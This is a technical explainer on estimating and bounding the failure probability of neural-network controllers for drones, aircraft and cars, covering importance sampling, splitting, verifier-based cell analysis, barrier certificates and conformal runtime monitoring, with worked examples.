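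Recent work mostly deals with high-dimensional proposals. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* searches the input space of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into realistic disturbances. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that a proposal with too many free parameters fits the noise in its few samples, so it restricts the proposal to a few directions. It tests this on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

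The problem also arises on real robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a controller for the four-legged robot Go2 fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Collecting 100 failures by ordinary sampling would take about 280,000 runs, and 50 trials with a physical robot would have a 98% chance of containing no failures. The paper therefore samples risky situations more often, while including enough of the others so that any situation can still be drawn.

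These estimates are hard to check because the true probability is usually unknown. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies generative models, where the randomness comes from the model's own output rather than from wind or traffic, and builds the proposal distribution by altering the model's weights. It tests the method against separately estimated reference values for more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10^-9. A similar benchmark would be useful for controllers, since comparing an estimate with a known answer is the surest way to find a missed failure type.

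### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The tester defines levels of danger that a run passes on its way to failure. For the drone, level 1 might be straying half a metre from the planned path, level 2 straying a metre, and so on up to level 6, an unsafe landing. If p₁ is the probability of reaching level 1, and each later p_k is the probability of reaching level k from level k − 1, then

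p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₆.

With all six at 0.1, p is one in a million.

The tester starts 5,400 ordinary landings and runs each one until it reaches level 1 or ends. About 540 reach level 1, and the simulator saves its complete state when each one does, including the network's memory. The tester then starts 5,400 partial runs from the saved states, about ten from each, with new random gusts. About 540 of these reach level 2, and the tester repeats the procedure up to level 6. The estimate of p is the product of the six observed fractions.

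The number 5,400 comes from the precision the tester wants. With n runs, the squared relative error of one fraction is about

(1 − p_k) / (n · p_k) = 0.9 / (0.1n) = 9/n.

If the six levels are independent, their squared relative errors add up to 54/n. A relative error of 10% means 54/n = 0.01, so n = 5,400 per level, or 32,400 partial runs in total. For ordinary runs, the same formula gives 1/(n · 10^-6) = 0.01, so n is 100 million.

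In practice, the levels are not independent. Ten runs that start from the same saved state share their history up to that point, and by level 6 all the surviving runs may descend from a handful of the original landings. The true error is then larger than 10%. As with importance sampling, the tester can repeat the whole procedure to see how much the estimates vary. The tester can also count how many of the original landings have descendants at the last level.

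The choice of levels matters just as much. Suppose a motor fault crashes the drone straight from a normal descent in one landing out of 100,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the first 5,400 runs includes such a crash, and the later runs all start from drones that have already strayed. The tester would then report about one crash per million landings when the true rate is eleven per million. Splitting also needs a simulator that can resume from any saved state, and enough randomness after that point for the copies to diverge.

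*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) combines this stepwise approach with learning. It moves a set of simulated scenarios gradually towards failure by following the slope of the danger score, and uses the original distribution to keep them realistic. Its applications include rocket design, a formally verified system under changed conditions, and a comparison of two learned navigation systems.

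### Searching for failures

Falsification ignores probabilities and searches for a run that breaks the safety property. An optimiser chooses the gusts and the start position, simulates the landing, and adjusts its choices to lower the robustness score until the drone crashes. Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement-learning agent for this search, with a higher reward for disturbances that are likely as well as harmful.

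*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck system, along with a diffusion model trained to generate disturbances that cause failures. Both methods found failures where ordinary sampling had found none. The paper then extracted the patterns of sensor noise common to the failures so that engineers could reproduce them in other scenarios.

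A single crash found this way proves that the controller can fail under conditions the simulator allows, but it doesn't show how often. If the search finds no crashes, that doesn't give a bound on p either, because the zero-failure rule requires every run to have a chance p of exposing a failure, and runs chosen by a search have no such known chance. In the drone example, the search would soon find that gusts lower the score and might use all 10,000 runs on gusts. After engineers had retrained the network to withstand them, the same search could find no crashes while the sun still caused four in 100,000 landings.

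Hand-picked test scenarios have a similar gap, because the tester can't infer anything about p from the results without knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared such tests with mileage-based testing and found that neither is always better.

Pranger and colleagues also object that a search for failures in a learned controller gives no assurance when it finds none, because nobody knows how much of the state space it covered. Their method needs a model of the environment. It assumes that the network takes the most dangerous available action in every state not yet tested, so the resulting bound covers those states too.

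## Bounding the failure probability from a model instead of from runs

An engineer who knows the system's equations and the probabilities of its disturbances can calculate a bound on p without sampling any runs. The claim is then p ≤ ε, with no error chance δ, because the bound doesn't depend on a sample that could be unrepresentative. Like a bound from simulated runs, it holds only as far as the model is accurate.

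These methods need the network's weights, but they can bound probabilities far too small for a test to show.

### Working backwards from touchdown

In the three-step landing from the first section, adding up the failing runs gave p = 3.9% for a network that always corrects hard. We can get the same answer by starting at touchdown and working backwards. There, the failure probability is 1% for a centred drone and 50% for a drifting one. One step earlier, it is

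0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45% for a centred drone, and

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8% for a drifting one.

Going back one more step gives 3.8% and 4.9%, and weighting these by the start probabilities gives 3.9%. With two states and 500 steps, this method takes about 1,000 small sums, even though there are more than 10^150 possible runs.

A real drone's position varies continuously, so the engineer divides the state space into boxes called cells and calculates one figure per cell. The network may choose different actions in different parts of a cell, so the engineer finds all of them with a neural-network verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole box of inputs.

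*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs. The verifier breaks the network into simple operations and bounds each in turn. One of the paper's examples is ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, the ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and the result is between 3 and 4. The verifier actually uses sloping lines as bounds, which are tighter than fixed limits. To rule out an action in a cell, it shows that some other action always scores higher there. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the cell and tries again, processing tens of thousands of cells in parallel on a graphics processor.

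The backward calculation then assumes the worst wherever a cell leaves something open:

V_t(c) = max_a Σ_i q_i · max_{c′} V_{t+1}(c′).

Here V_t(c) is the bound for cell c at step t, and it equals 1 if the cell contains an unsafe state. The first maximum is over every action a that the verifier could not rule out. Each action has several possible outcomes, such as "gust" or "no gust", and outcome i has probability q_i. The second maximum is over every cell c′ that outcome i can reach from anywhere in c.

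### Where the overestimate comes from

Each maximum can make the bound too high. Suppose "centred" and "drifting" are two cells, and the network corrects hard everywhere in the drifting cell except one small corner, where it corrects gently. The verifier finds both actions, so the calculation must use the gentle one for the whole cell. The bound is then 5.5%, the same as for a network that always corrects gently, although the true p may be close to 3.9%.

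The second maximum can do more damage. Suppose a drone is two steps from touchdown and has to land within 1 metre of the pad's centre. In each step, with probability 0.9, the network moves it half a metre towards the centre, or all the way if it is closer than that. With probability 0.1, a gust pushes it half a metre outwards instead. A drone that starts within a metre of the centre misses the pad only if both steps bring a gust, so its failure probability is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The calculation gives these bounds:

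| Cell (distance from the centre) | At touchdown | One step before | Two steps before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells: 0–1 m | 0% | 10% | 19% |
| Two cells: 1–2 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four cells: 0–0.5 m | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Four cells: 0.5–1 m | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Four cells: 1–1.5 m | 100% | 10% | 19% |
| Four cells: 1.5–2 m | 100% | 100% | 19% |

With two cells, the bound for the inner cell is 19%, while the true figure is 1%. Ten percentage points come from drones hit by a gust in the first step. They end up at most 1.5 metres out, where one correction would bring them back to the pad. But the calculation tracks only which cell a drone is in, so it assumes the worst point in the outer cell, 2 metres out, where one correction isn't enough. The other 9 points come from drones that had no gust in the first step. They are within half a metre of the centre, but the calculation treats them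 as if they were at the edge of the pad. With four cells, both errors disappear and the bound is exactly 1%.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a collision-avoidance system loosely based on the real ACAS X. Once a second, the system gives the pilot one of nine instructions, such as "do not climb". It uses a different small network depending on the previous instruction, and each network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A failure is a near miss, in which two aircraft come within about 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. In the model, a pilot told to manoeuvre accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

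The team first tried a simplified version in which the other aircraft starts with a fixed, steep rate of descent. The bound below is for the worst situation 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Cells | Bound on the near-miss probability |
|---|---|
| 340,000 | 100% |
| 690,000 | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 37.2% |
| 8.9 million | 3.05% |
| 12 million | 2.68% |

Splitting cells only to determine the network's actions gave a useless bound (first row). Also splitting cells that could lead to both safe and dangerous states produced nearly all the improvement (next three rows). The last row adds further splits where the choice of action mattered.

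The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 6.05%. The worst case was two aircraft descending fast, one about 200 metres below the other. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. These bounds hold for every start state in the range, so they don't depend on the choice of start distribution, which changed p by a factor of eleven in an earlier example. The calculation also revealed a programming error in how the team had generated the networks' policy.

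The near-miss probability of 6% per encounter is an upper limit for the worst starting state, under a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot, rather than an estimate of the actual risk. The bounds were slightly higher than the results of simulations from the same states. The main obstacle is that the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This makes the method infeasible for the landing drone, which has a dozen state variables, and Katz and colleagues rule it out for controllers that work from images.

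### Controllers with faults

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies a similar calculation to hardware faults. In its tests, the physics is deterministic, but each action has a 20% chance of being carried out twice. The paper's algorithm, MOSAIC, follows boxes of start states forward, splitting a box whenever the network outputs different actions for states within it. It then computes the worst-case failure probability over the resulting tree of boxes.

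The tests used a pendulum with two state variables and Cartpole with four, and networks with three layers of 64 neurons. For the pendulum, the bound on the failure probability was exactly zero in part of the start region, which no number of test runs could establish. However, the horizon was only seven steps, and the pendulum already required up to 160,000 boxes and 50 minutes, so a 500-step landing is far beyond this version of the method.

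### A function that does not rise on average

Another approach avoids following the system through time. The engineer looks for a function B that assigns a danger level to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average of B after one step is at most B(x).

If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is at most B(x₀). To see why, let the system run for n steps, but freeze it if it becomes unsafe. The average of B never rises, so at the end it is still at most B(x₀). Frozen runs have B ≥ 1 and all others have B ≥ 0, so the average is also at least the share of frozen runs. Therefore

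P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ average of B at the end ≤ B(x₀).

This bound holds for every n, and therefore over an unlimited horizon. It is Ville's inequality, which earlier limited a gambler's chance of ever reaching a stake of 1/δ. A quantity whose average never rises is called a supermartingale, and engineers call B a barrier function or a supermartingale certificate.

The third condition is often too strict. A hovering drone that can drift away eventually will, so no function can give a useful bound for an unlimited horizon. For H steps, the engineer can let the average rise by a small amount β per step. If B is at most η at every start state, the same argument gives

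p ≤ η + βH.

Suppose a hovering drone moves 10 centimetres outwards with probability 0.2 in each step and 10 centimetres inwards with probability 0.8, or stays put if it is already at the centre. It is unsafe 1 metre out, which is ten moves away. Let k be its distance in moves and try B = 4^{k−10}, which equals 1 at the limit. Between the centre and the limit, the average after one step is

0.2 × 4B + 0.8 × B/4 = B,

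so B neither rises nor falls. At the centre, the drone can't move inwards, and the average rises by 0.6 × 4^{−10}. This is β. For a drone that starts at the centre and hovers for 500 steps, the bound is

4^{−10} × (1 + 0.6 × 500) ≈ 0.029%.

The true figure is about 0.02%. Supporting the same bound by sampling, with 95% confidence, would take about 10,400 runs without a failure.

If the limit is 2 metres instead of 1, the same formula gives a failure probability below one in three billion, which would take about 11 billion runs without a failure to confirm. But this bound is very sensitive to the model. If the real probability of moving outwards is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the bound becomes nine in a million, more than 30,000 times as high.

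*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) treats barrier functions as a form of the backward calculation. The exact probability of ever failing, as a function of the state, meets all three conditions, so it is itself a barrier function. It is also the smallest one, because every other barrier function is an upper bound on it.

### Finding the function

The formula for B was easy to guess in the drone example, but when the system contains a neural network, a computer has to search for one. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, search among polynomials of degree four. They first train one network to imitate the whole closed loop, controller and physics together, and add random noise to its predictions. They then divide the state space into regions, bound the network's output in each region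 between linear functions, and use an optimiser to find the polynomial with the smallest η + βH.

The bounds on p got worse quickly as the systems and networks grew. For a pendulum, the bound was 0.5% with one layer of 64 neurons but 51% with five such layers. For Cartpole with one layer of 128 neurons, it was 40% after almost four hours of computation. For the largest system, which had six state variables and a network with one layer of 512 neurons, it was 91%.

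Even these figures seem to apply only to a single step, because the published values of β fit the formula only if H = 1. In the best pendulum result, β was 0.5%, which would by itself raise the bound on the failure probability to 100% after 200 steps. Adding a second controller that pushes the state towards the lowest point of B gave much better results. With the tighter of the two methods for bounding the network, β fell to one in a million, which adds only 0.05 percentage points over 500 steps. The certificate then covers both controllers together. It also covers only the network that imitates the system, so a separate argument has to show that the imitation is accurate.

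Mathias Lechner, Đorđe Žikelić, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger replaced the polynomial with a second neural network. They trained it to meet the conditions at sampled states, then used a verifier to check the conditions over the whole region, adding any state where a condition failed to the training data. The verifier evaluates the conditions on a grid. If nothing in the system changes faster than a known rate, a condition that holds with enough margin at every grid point also holds between the points. Passing this check proves that the conditions hold, regardless of how the network was trained. But the number of grid points, like the number of cells, grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

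Recent work tries to make the search easier. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together. It notes that existing deep controllers often fail certification, and a failed attempt gives no clear guidance on how to improve them. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also computes both at once. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) designs controllers that stay safe for a finite number of steps with a chosen probability, and demonstrates them on a real four-legged robot. However, it builds the guarantee into the controller, which is easier than certifying a network that someone else has trained.

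*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) builds the certificate from the value function that many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate. This function gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If states that meet the goal earn a reward of 1, and the controller is certain to reach them, the value rises on average along the way. Subtracting it from its maximum gives a function that falls on average, as a certificate should. The proof also covers continuous systems, but the experiments used a small grid world with finitely many states. The theorem requires the controller to succeed with probability 1, so it gives no bound for one that occasionally fails. The paper also reports that, as of 2026, existing methods of searching for certificates do not scale well to large or continuous state spaces.

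### Measuring the camera and calculating the rest

If the drone finds the pad with a camera, the engineer may know the physics well but has no usable equation for the images. Mixed methods measure the camera's error statistically and analyze the rest exhaustively.

Suppose a vision network estimates the drone's sideways position from each image. The engineer flies 919 test landings and notes the largest position error in any of them, say 12 centimetres. By the zero-failure rule, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that the error stays within 12 centimetres throughout at least 99.5% of future landings. The analysis then ignores the images and assumes an adversary may shift each position estimate by up to 12 centimetres.

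A landing can fail in two ways. Either the camera error exceeds its limit at some point, or it stays within the limit and the gusts cause a failure anyway. The probabilities add up:

p ≤ ε_camera + ε_gusts.

If the camera's share is 0.5% and a barrier function bounds the gusts' share at 0.3%, then p is at most 0.8%. This bound again has an error chance δ, here 1%, because the camera limit comes from samples. The sum doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent, but the barrier calculation does require the next gust to be independent of the camera error.

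*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and gives each its own limit on vision error, because the errors depend on where the system is and a single limit would be wasteful. It sets the limits with conformal prediction, which ranks past errors to bound the next one. With M regions, each limit may fail in a share ε/M of runs, so the total is at most ε. A follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), lets the shares differ between regions. A larger share for a region with large errors can tighten its limit considerably.

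Both papers use the underpowered car that has to climb a hill. A vision network estimates the car's position from 400 by 600 pixel images, blurred to make the task harder, and a controller with two layers of 16 neurons sets the thrust. The physics has no noise, so the whole 5% error budget goes to the camera. After measuring the camera's errors, both papers compute, for each of 90 steps, a set of positions and speeds that contains the car's true state as long as the limits on those errors hold. With seven regions, the total width of these sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose limits depend on time. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that overlaps several regions splits into branches. With only two or three regions, the new method did worse than the best version of the old one.

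The mixed method needs many runs if the only goal is to bound p. Geng and colleagues used 1,500 runs to set the camera limits. If none of those runs had failed, the zero-failure rule would have given p ≤ 0.2% with 95% confidence, without any analysis, while the mixed method aims for 5%. However, the mixed method also gives a region for every step, which a planner can use to keep other vehicles out of the way. In the earlier paper, the controller also received the car's true speed, since a single image can't show it. The follow-up includes a small racing car with a laser scanner, which is closer to a real vehicle, but its controller is conventional and only the perception is neural.

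### Choosing between a model and samples

| | Sampling | Cells | Barrier function | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer has to know | How to run the system | Equations, noise, network weights | Equations, noise, network weights | Equations and controller, plus measured sensor errors |
| Error chance δ | Yes | None | None | Yes, from the sensor data |
| State variables in the examples | No direct limit | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 | 2 for the hill-climbing car |
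| Neural networks in the examples | Any size | 5 layers of 25, 3 layers of 64 | Up to 512 neurons in a layer | Controller with 2 layers of 16, vision network of any size |
| Steps covered | Any number that is practical to run | 7 to 40 | Apparently 1 for Mazouz and colleagues | 90 |

For most neural controllers, sampling is the only practical choice, and it usually gives a tighter bound. The 6.05% bound of Katz and colleagues took ten days to compute, while about 74 simulated encounters without a near miss would support the same bound with 99% confidence. But the sampled bound would hold only for the distribution of starting states that produced those encounters. The cell method is worth the computation when the state has few variables and the engineer needs a bound for every starting state, for example because an opponent might choose where the system starts.

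Barrier functions are most attractive when the target failure probability is one in a million or less, if the engineer trusts the noise model at probabilities that small. A mixed method makes sense when only the sensor lacks good equations and the engineer needs to know which states the system can be in at each step.

The engineer can also use the model for only part of the problem. The previous section's importance-sampling test with 5,990 landings depended on a proof that landings without a strong gust never fail. Exhaustive analysis of the model might provide that proof. This is easier than analyzing the full problem because the analysis can leave out strong gusts and needs no probabilities for weaker ones.

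## Monitoring a run in progress

During a landing, the drone's behaviour so far is evidence about how that landing will end, but an offline bound on p does not use this evidence.

Suppose the drone drifts off course within the first 300 steps in 5% of landings, and 18% of those landings fail. Of the other 95%, about 0.1% fail. The overall failure probability is 0.05 × 18% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1%, so a certificate with ε = 1% still holds even though the risk is uneven.

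A monitor that warned of every early drift would catch about 90% of the failures. It would also be wrong in 82% of its warnings, because most drifting drones recover. (The next section covers what to do after a warning.)

| | Offline checking | Online monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All future landings | This landing |
| Evidence | Complete test runs or a model | The steps flown so far, plus past runs |
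| Result | A bound on p | "Safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell" |
| Time available | Hours or days | Milliseconds |

Repeating the offline test from the drone's current state would take too long. At step 300, the drone has four seconds left in its run, but at the speeds assumed earlier, the calls to the network for 459 simulated continuations would take between 1.5 and 6 minutes. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) rules out statistical model checking for live use because it would have to start again at every new state.

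Ordinary runtime verification declares a run safe only if every possible continuation is safe, and unsafe only if every continuation is unsafe. While a strong gust could still blow the drone off the pad, the answer is "cannot tell", and it may stay that way almost until touchdown. A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the run and can answer much earlier, but some of its answers will be wrong, so the engineer needs a bound on how often that happens.

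### Training a network to give the verdict

One approach is to run the slow simulations beforehand and train a second network on the results. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) simulated a system from thousands of states and labelled each state by whether the system became unsafe within a time limit. A network trained on these labels then classified a new state in about a millisecond.

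The method was tested on models of a spiking neuron, an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter's controller. The best networks misclassified at most 0.07% of the test states as safe. Where unsafe states were rare, the training data included extra examples close to each one. The finished networks' error rates were also checked on new states, using the same kind of hypothesis test as statistical model checking.

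The systems were deterministic, so each state had only one possible outcome. With randomness, such as gusty wind, a drone can land safely or crash from the same state, so no single label is always right. The test states were also spread evenly over the state space, so the error rate could be quite different on the states that real flights pass through. Later work, called neural predictive monitoring, uses conformal prediction to handle the network's errors.

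### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose that at step 300, a network predicts how far from the pad's centre the drone will touch down. The engineer tests it on 19 calibration runs not used in its training and records how much each prediction fell short of the true distance. The largest shortfall is 30 centimetres.

On the next landing, the error will exceed 30 centimetres with probability at most 5%. The new error and the 19 old ones all come from the same path measure, so each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest, and the new one is the largest with probability 1/20.

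In general, the engineer sorts the K calibration errors and takes C to be the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1 among all the errors. It is at most C exactly when its rank is at most k, so

P(new error ≤ C) = k/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise this probability. The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from independent runs under one path measure satisfy this condition. Errors from training runs don't, because the network was fitted to those runs and its errors on them are usually smaller. Live runs under changed conditions may not satisfy it either, as a later section explains.

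The proof makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how good the network is. If the predictor is bad, C is large and the monitor rarely returns a verdict, but the bound still holds.

C is finite only if k is at most K, which requires K ≥ (1 − α)/α. That means at least 19 calibration runs for α = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

### Scoring a whole run

To apply this to a safety rule, the engineer needs one number per run. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, and it comes with a way of calculating the robustness score. A simple condition, such as "the drone is within 1 metre of the pad's centre", scores its margin. At 0.4 metres from the centre the score is 0.6, and at 1.5 metres it is −0.5. More complex rules combine these scores:

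| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| Not A | The score of A with the opposite sign |
| Always A, during some period | The lowest score of A in that period |
| Eventually A, during some period | The highest score of A in that period |

A run obeys the rule if its robustness score is positive and breaks it if the score is negative. Suppose a drone has to touch down within 1 metre of the centre of the landing area and at no more than 1 metre per second. A touchdown 0.4 metres out at 0.7 metres per second has margins of 0.6 and 0.3, so its robustness score is 0.3, the smaller of the two. Taking the smaller margin compares metres with metres per second, so the engineer may want to rescale the margins first so that equal values are equally serious.

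### Bounding the error in the score

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes two monitors that combine conformal prediction with this score. Both use a network that predicts the system's future states from those observed so far.

The direct monitor joins the 300 observed steps to the 200 predicted ones and calculates the score ρ̂ of the combined run. The engineer does the same for every calibration run, stopping each at step 300. The true score ρ of a calibration run is known, so the engineer can calculate the error

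R = ρ̂ − ρ,

which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. Ranking these errors gives C. In a new run, with probability at least 1 − α,

ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C.

The monitor declares the run safe if the predicted score ρ̂ is greater than C, because the lower bound on ρ, ρ̂ − C, is then positive. If C is 0.25, a drone with a predicted score of 0.4 has a lower bound of 0.15, so the monitor declares it safe. If the predicted score is 0.1, the lower bound is −0.15 and the result is inconclusive. To add an "unsafe" verdict, the engineer can rank the errors in the other direction and obtain an upper bound on ρ.

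The prediction network doesn't depend on the safety rule. If the operator switches to a smaller pad, the engineer only has to recalculate the scores of the calibration runs and rank the errors again. A network trained to predict the verdict or the score directly would need retraining.

### Bounding every future state

The indirect monitor bounds the error in every predicted state before it evaluates the rule. For each future step τ, the engineer ranks the distances between predicted and actual states in the calibration runs and uses the ranking to set a radius C_τ. The monitor then calculates the lowest score the run could have if every state stayed within C_τ of its prediction, and declares the run safe if that score is positive.

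For example, the predicted touchdown point might be 0.5 metres from the centre, with a radius of 0.3 metres. In the worst case the drone lands 0.8 metres out, which leaves a margin of 0.2 metres.

All the radii must hold at once, so the engineer divides α by the number of predicted steps. With 200 steps and α = 5%, each step gets 0.025%, and the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 3,999. The result is also cautious, because the calculation covers the case where every state is at its worst at the same time.

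The indirect monitor does, however, show which part of the rule is at risk of being violated and when. A warning that the drone may be too far to the left at step 470 is more useful to a flight planner than a single low score.

The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues uses a version that doesn't divide α. Each calibration run gets a single error covering all its predicted steps, such as the largest error after dividing each step's error by the typical error at that step. Ranking these errors once gives the radii for all steps, so 19 calibration runs are again enough for α = 5%.

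### Tests on an aircraft and a car

The 2023 paper tests both monitors on a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The rule is that the aircraft must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). The prediction network's only input is the altitudes so far. The paper uses 1,520 runs to train the network and another 5,680 for calibration.

With α = 5%, the error in the predicted score stayed within the direct monitor's bound in 96 of 100 test runs. Neither monitor declared safe any run that later broke the rule, and the indirect monitor gave clearly more cautious bounds. The aircraft's controller was conventional, so these runs did not test the monitors with a neural controller.

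The other test did involve neural controllers. Each of the two steered a car round a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA, with random noise added to its commands. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a barrier function learned from expert driving. Each had 200 calibration runs, far too few for the indirect monitor, so Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct monitor.

The tests used two rules. One required the car to stay within a set distance of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. The other allowed it to stray past a smaller distance, but only if it returned within five seconds and then stayed close for another five.

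| Controller and rule | Error within the bound | Declared safe, then broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, staying in the lane | 95 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Barrier function, staying in the lane | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Imitation, returning to the centre | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Barrier function, returning to the centre | 92 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The bound held in 92 of 100 test runs, which is consistent with the intended 95% because the 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 96%. The survey reports a larger test on the F-16, with 500 different calibration sets of 700 runs each. Coverage, the share of new runs in which the bound holds, clustered around the intended 95% for the direct monitor and was well above it for the indirect one.

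### An average over calibration sets

The 95% is an average over two random draws, the new run and the calibration set. In practice, an engineer calibrates once and then uses the same C for thousands of landings, so an unlucky calibration set can leave the monitor with too small a C for as long as it is in service.

If the errors vary continuously, the coverage obtained from a random calibration set of K runs follows a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − l and l, where l is (K + 1)α rounded down. With 19 runs and α = 5%, coverage is below 90% for about 14% of calibration sets. At the same α, the standard deviation of coverage is 1.5 percentage points with the CARLA study's 200 runs and 0.3 percentage points with the F-16 study's 5,680.

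A stronger guarantee limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set:

P_cal( P(new error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over calibration sets and the inner one over new runs. This has the same two-part form as the offline guarantee.

To get this guarantee, the engineer chooses a larger C. With 200 calibration runs and α = δ = 5%, an exact binomial calculation sets C to the 196th smallest error instead of the 191st. The engineer also needs at least 59 runs instead of 19, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but at these settings it needs about 600 runs to give a finite bound.

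The same distinction applies when engineers use conformal prediction offline. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) certify a neural controller for a simulated car at 99.9% after 1,000 runs without a failure. That figure is an average guarantee. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule supports only 99.7%.

### Declared safe and then unsafe

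The miss rate α limits the probability that the monitor declares a run safe *and* the run is then unsafe. For the direct monitor, this follows from the error bound. If the predicted score is above C and the true score is zero or less, they differ by more than C, which happens with probability at most α.

An operator who has just received a "safe" verdict wants to know something else, namely how often runs with that verdict go wrong. The guarantee only implies

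P(unsafe, given declared safe) ≤ α / P(declared safe).

If the monitor declares 95% of runs safe, then with α = 5% up to 5.3% of those runs may fail. If it declares only 10% safe, up to half of those may fail. The theorem for the direct monitor is easy to misread on this point because its wording is that the run obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − α *if* the predicted score exceeds C. According to a footnote, the probabilities are unconditional, so they don't take the observed part of the run into account.

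For the landing drone, α = 5% would be useless, because a monitor that classified every landing as safe would meet that target. Its miss rate would be 1%, the drone's overall failure probability p. An engineer therefore has to set α well below p. The monitor that warns of every early drift has a miss rate of about 0.1%, and guaranteeing that rate by conformal prediction takes at least 999 calibration runs.

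Other ways of counting give very different figures for the same drift monitor:

| Measure | Drift monitor |
|---|---|
| Landings declared safe that then fail, as a share of all landings | 0.1% |
| The same, as a share of landings declared safe | 0.1% |
| The same, as a share of landings that fail | 10% |
| False warnings, as a share of all warnings | 82% |

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) count misses as a share of the runs that become unsafe. Their monitor is for test pilots, who fly difficult manoeuvres in aircraft whose characteristics are only partly known. The team simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft until 50 runs had become unsafe, meaning that the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

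The monitor uses the last three observations to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It compares the prediction with the nearest safe and unsafe examples and alerts the pilot if the unsafe one is relatively close. Conformal prediction sets the alert threshold using only the 50 unsafe runs, so the guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor does not alert the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before the failure.

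In tests on 500 new runs, repeated with ten different training sets, the measured miss rate stayed below its limit. The monitor also gave fewer false alerts than three of the four alternatives. The fourth alternative used the predicted sideways acceleration directly, which works only when the engineer can write the safety limit as a formula. A warning of 0.25 seconds leaves a pilot very little time to react.

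This way of counting doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a monitor can't meet the limit just by declaring everything safe. But the engineer has to collect failures, and at a failure rate of p = 1%, getting 50 unsafe landings takes about 5,000 simulated landings.

### Separate bounds for different kinds of run

Coverage can also be uneven. A bound that holds in 95% of landings might hold in every steady landing and fail in all of the 5% that drift, which are the ones that worry the operator most.

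The engineer can prevent this by calibrating the two groups separately. Among 1,000 calibration runs, about 50 would drift early, more than enough for a separate bound with α = 5%. The engineer can't keep splitting the runs into smaller groups indefinitely, because each group needs enough calibration runs of its own. The survey notes that a guarantee for every individual situation is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible situations.

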